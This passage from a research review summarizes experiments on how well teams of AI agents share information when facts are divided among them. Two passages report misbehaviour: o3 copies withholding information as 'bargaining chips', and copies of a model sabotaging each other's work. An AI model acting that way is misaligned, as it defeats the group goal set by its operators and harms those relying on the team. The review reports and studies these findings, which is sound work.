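People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while fully informed people scored 60.4%, so discussion closed about 54% of the gap. Agents running GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion and 23.3% after it, while a fully informed agent scored 73.3%, so discussion closed about 31% of the gap.

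To find out where the teams failed, Li and colleagues changed the rules of discussion on 18 tasks:

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives a few relevant facts and a doubt about the leading option, then votes | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent reveals all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

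Agents given all the facts nearly always used them correctly, so the main weakness was in sharing them. A compartmentalized fleet could not make every copy reveal everything, but it might let copies share a few facts they consider relevant. This alone gave GPT-4.1 most of the benefit.

Telling agents to share information helped less than rules that made them share it. Telling teams of GPT-4.1 that members might have different facts raised their score on three tasks from 23% to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. Larger teams also gained less from discussion. Teams of three gained 35 percentage points and teams of seven gained less than one, though the two team sizes had different tasks.

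Li and colleagues designed the tasks to mislead. They kept a computer-generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it when it had all the facts and usually failed when it didn't. The gap would probably be smaller in a fleet whose shared briefing favors the right answer. However, an enemy could try to create a hidden profile by planting a decoy that every vehicle can see.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. For each decision, they identified a minimal set of facts, all of them necessary, and gave each agent one fact. A coordinator chose which agent spoke. Averaged over eight models, including GPT-5.5, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single agent with all the facts.

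It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents first had to find their facts in long documents. A single agent would probably score lower there too, so the first figure is the cleaner measure of teamwork. But a search vehicle also has to find the important facts itself, since nobody has marked the damaged bridge as the part of its observations that matters.

### Copies that keep facts to themselves

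*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed almost every obstacle to sharing information. Ten copies of a model each started with some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks that each required four pieces. A public directory listed who had which piece. Asking and sending were free, and the instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting its tasks promptly.

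Copies of o3 completed 34 tasks (17%), while copies of the less capable o3-mini completed 103 (50%). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. Across the eight models tested, general ability did not predict the results.

These percentages measure finished work, so a low one could mean that the copies did not share, or that they failed to ask for pieces or submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for pieces and submit tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its recorded private reasoning, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way.

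When the program made the requests, o3-mini reached only 17% of the optimum, compared with 50% on its own. The automated version of the test may therefore also have measured how well a copy handles a large number of requests.

Still, copies with the same weights and the same instruction to help the group sometimes bargained with each other as if they were competitors. This is agency friction, which identical copies are supposed to avoid. The set-up may have encouraged it, because each copy had its own revenue and could see everyone else's. Paying copies of o3 a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled their output. A fleet's operator could choose not to keep individual scores, but would be wise to test whether the copies share information without a reward.

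Copies can also conflict because they do not know each other's orders. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon mistook each other's work for deliberate interference and began to sabotage it. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

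These orders really were incompatible, which should be rare in a fleet with one commander. But compartments can make compatible orders look incompatible. For example, a vehicle may have to leave a promising depot for a convoy it knows nothing about.

### What limits on messages take away

Agents could have solved most of the problems described so far by communicating more or better. But limits on what agents may tell each other can cause losses that no amount of skill would prevent.

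*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 right answers out of 60, while passing on the product details gave all 60.

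An estimate can still be more useful than a bare recommendation. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove this for perfect reasoners in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. To illustrate with their numbers, suppose two copies must choose between a northern and a southern road. The first copy has a fact that makes the northern road 70% likely to be better. The second has a fact that lowers this to 55%, so it recommends the northern road too. It would have made the same recommendation if its fact had strengthened the case, so the first copy learns nothing from it. But the first copy has another fact that, combined with the second copy's, lowers the probability to 45%. If the second copy had reported "55%", the first could have worked out that the southern road was more likely to be better.

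With these numbers, copies that exchange only recommendations choose differently from a fully informed copy in a quarter of cases. This does little damage because the two roads are almost equally good in those cases. Overall, the copies pick the better road 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a fully informed copy.

Language models may need help to benefit from stating probabilities. When Shi and colleagues asked models to do this in a maze task, the probabilities were often no more useful than recommendations. Correcting them for bias consistently improved the results.

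Asking first can greatly reduce how much information agents need to send. Suppose one copy has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and another needs one of them. If the first copy doesn't know which entry is needed, it must send roughly 1,000 bits to be reliable. If the second copy asks, it can name the entry in ten bits, and the first can answer in one. The same reduction applies when a broker releases facts on request.

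Chu and Shen tested this with tables of 16 or 64 entries and limited delivered messages to 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when they could ask first, and 74 when the table's owner had to send entries without knowing the question. A small Gemma model gained nothing from asking, because it often left the question out of its message. Compressing the table to fit within the limit also worked, but this would reveal every entry.

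A limit on message length can be fairly tight before it does much harm. Park and colleagues varied the length of messages between copies of GPT-5.5 on two kinds of legal task. Teams succeeded 55% of the time with 32 tokens per message (roughly two dozen words) and 79% of the time with 128 tokens. Using 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Extra messages can make a team perform worse. In a set of tax problems, some agents had long documents with no relevant facts but sent messages anyway. These teams succeeded 21% of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and repeated only the final decision, success rose to 69%. A boundary that kept those messages out would have helped the team even with no attacker to guard against.

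A planner can also ask too narrow a question. In financial tasks where one agent held most of the facts, the planner's question sometimes covered only some of them. Park and colleagues reduced the resulting disadvantage by listing the topics each agent had facts about, but not the facts themselves, and telling the agent to report on each topic.

### Forty-five copies with a common forum

Anthropic also tested what a team gains from shared context. It gave 45 copies of a model the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The copies shared a forum and checked each other's findings. For comparison, other copies searched independently in places the researchers assigned.

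Copies of Claude Mythos Preview that used the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. The independent copies found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas assigned to the independent copies, and within those areas the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

The copies with the forum could also choose where to search, so it is hard to tell how much the forum itself contributed. They did build tools and specialize in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, which suggests that a fleet might benefit from using both.

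Searching for flaws requires little coordination, because a copy that misses one does not spoil another copy's work. Anthropic also had teams of up to 80 copies build a computer game, whose parts depend on each other. All the games were bad. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but few of their changes were accepted into the shared version. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by hardly touching each other's files, so they compartmentalized the work without being told to. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

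A shared forum did not stop copies from duplicating work. When Anthropic asked a team to build impressive things, more than half of the copies chose one of two kinds of program. Copies with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 copies chose the same name for their branch of the code.

The copies were probably similar because they started with the same weights and instructions, not because they shared information. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and contexts to behave less alike. If so, different briefings might make a fleet's ideas more varied, which would be a small benefit of compartments.

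### Tokens and training

Teams of AI agents use a lot of computation. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an essay from the research organization Epoch AI, discusses Claude Research, a system in which several copies of Claude each investigate part of a question. The system uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. On an internal test, it outperformed a single copy of Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%.

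Much of the improvement from using a team of agents comes from the extra tokens the team uses, as Epoch AI acknowledges. A fairer comparison gives the team and a single agent the same token budget. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, makes this comparison and reaches the conclusion in its title. Processing the extra tokens would be harder for a vehicle with a small computer than for a data centre.

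In 2025, developers coordinated agents largely with handwritten prompts that assigned their roles. Epoch AI expects companies to train models for teamwork instead, much as training has replaced earlier tricks such as asking a model to think step by step. Epoch AI also notes that teams gain most on tasks that split into parts with little need for shared context. Compartmentalization should therefore do the least harm on these tasks.

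Park and colleagues provide some early evidence that such training works. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it only for the quality of the team's final decision. On one set of questions about company filings, its teams' average score rose from 22% to 41%. On another, it rose from 34% to 41%, even though these teams had four members and the model had trained on that kind of question only in teams of two or three. Agents also became more likely to speak up. But a model trained on one collection of contracts improved very little on another.

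The most capable models do much better than the rest. In August 2026, Anthropic reported hidden-profile tests on groups of four copies of the same model, with 400 runs per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Dividing the facts therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points for Mythos 5 and by more than 60 for the others.

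Recent models still have trouble in other settings. Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang reports in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. *Worse Together* (2026) examines how performance breaks down in teams of models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that serve several users.

However, the largest losses come from weaker models. Liu and colleagues tested only open models, and their figures of 80% to 100% are from one of them. Those figures are unlikely to predict well how much a fleet running the best model of late 2026 would lose.

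### How much of the loss would remain

Dividing facts among agents that can talk freely does not by itself make a task impossible, because they could pass everything to one member, which would then know as much as the single agent does. Nearly all of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from poor teamwork, unless there is too much information for one agent to take in. Making GPT-4.1 agents reveal all their facts removed most of the loss without changing the model, and the results for Mythos 5 suggest that better models can remove most of it on their own.

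Dividing information among agents causes a loss of its own when something limits their messages, and the size of the loss depends on what the limit keeps out. The loss is 2.5 percentage points for the two roads, but two agents that may exchange only estimates about the connectors can do no better than a coin toss, however capable they are, because a better model can't recover a fact it never received. A better rule about which facts to send might reduce the loss.

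Strict compartments would also keep agents from knowing what the team is trying to decide, which the agents in nearly all these experiments knew. The agent with the fact about the dam knew that the others were choosing a refuge, so it had a chance to see why the fact mattered. The vehicle that saw the damaged bridge had no such chance. Most of these experiments probably overstate how much a fleet of very capable copies would lose under compartments that let everyone know the question and share a few relevant facts, but probably understate how much it would lose if the compartments hid the question too.
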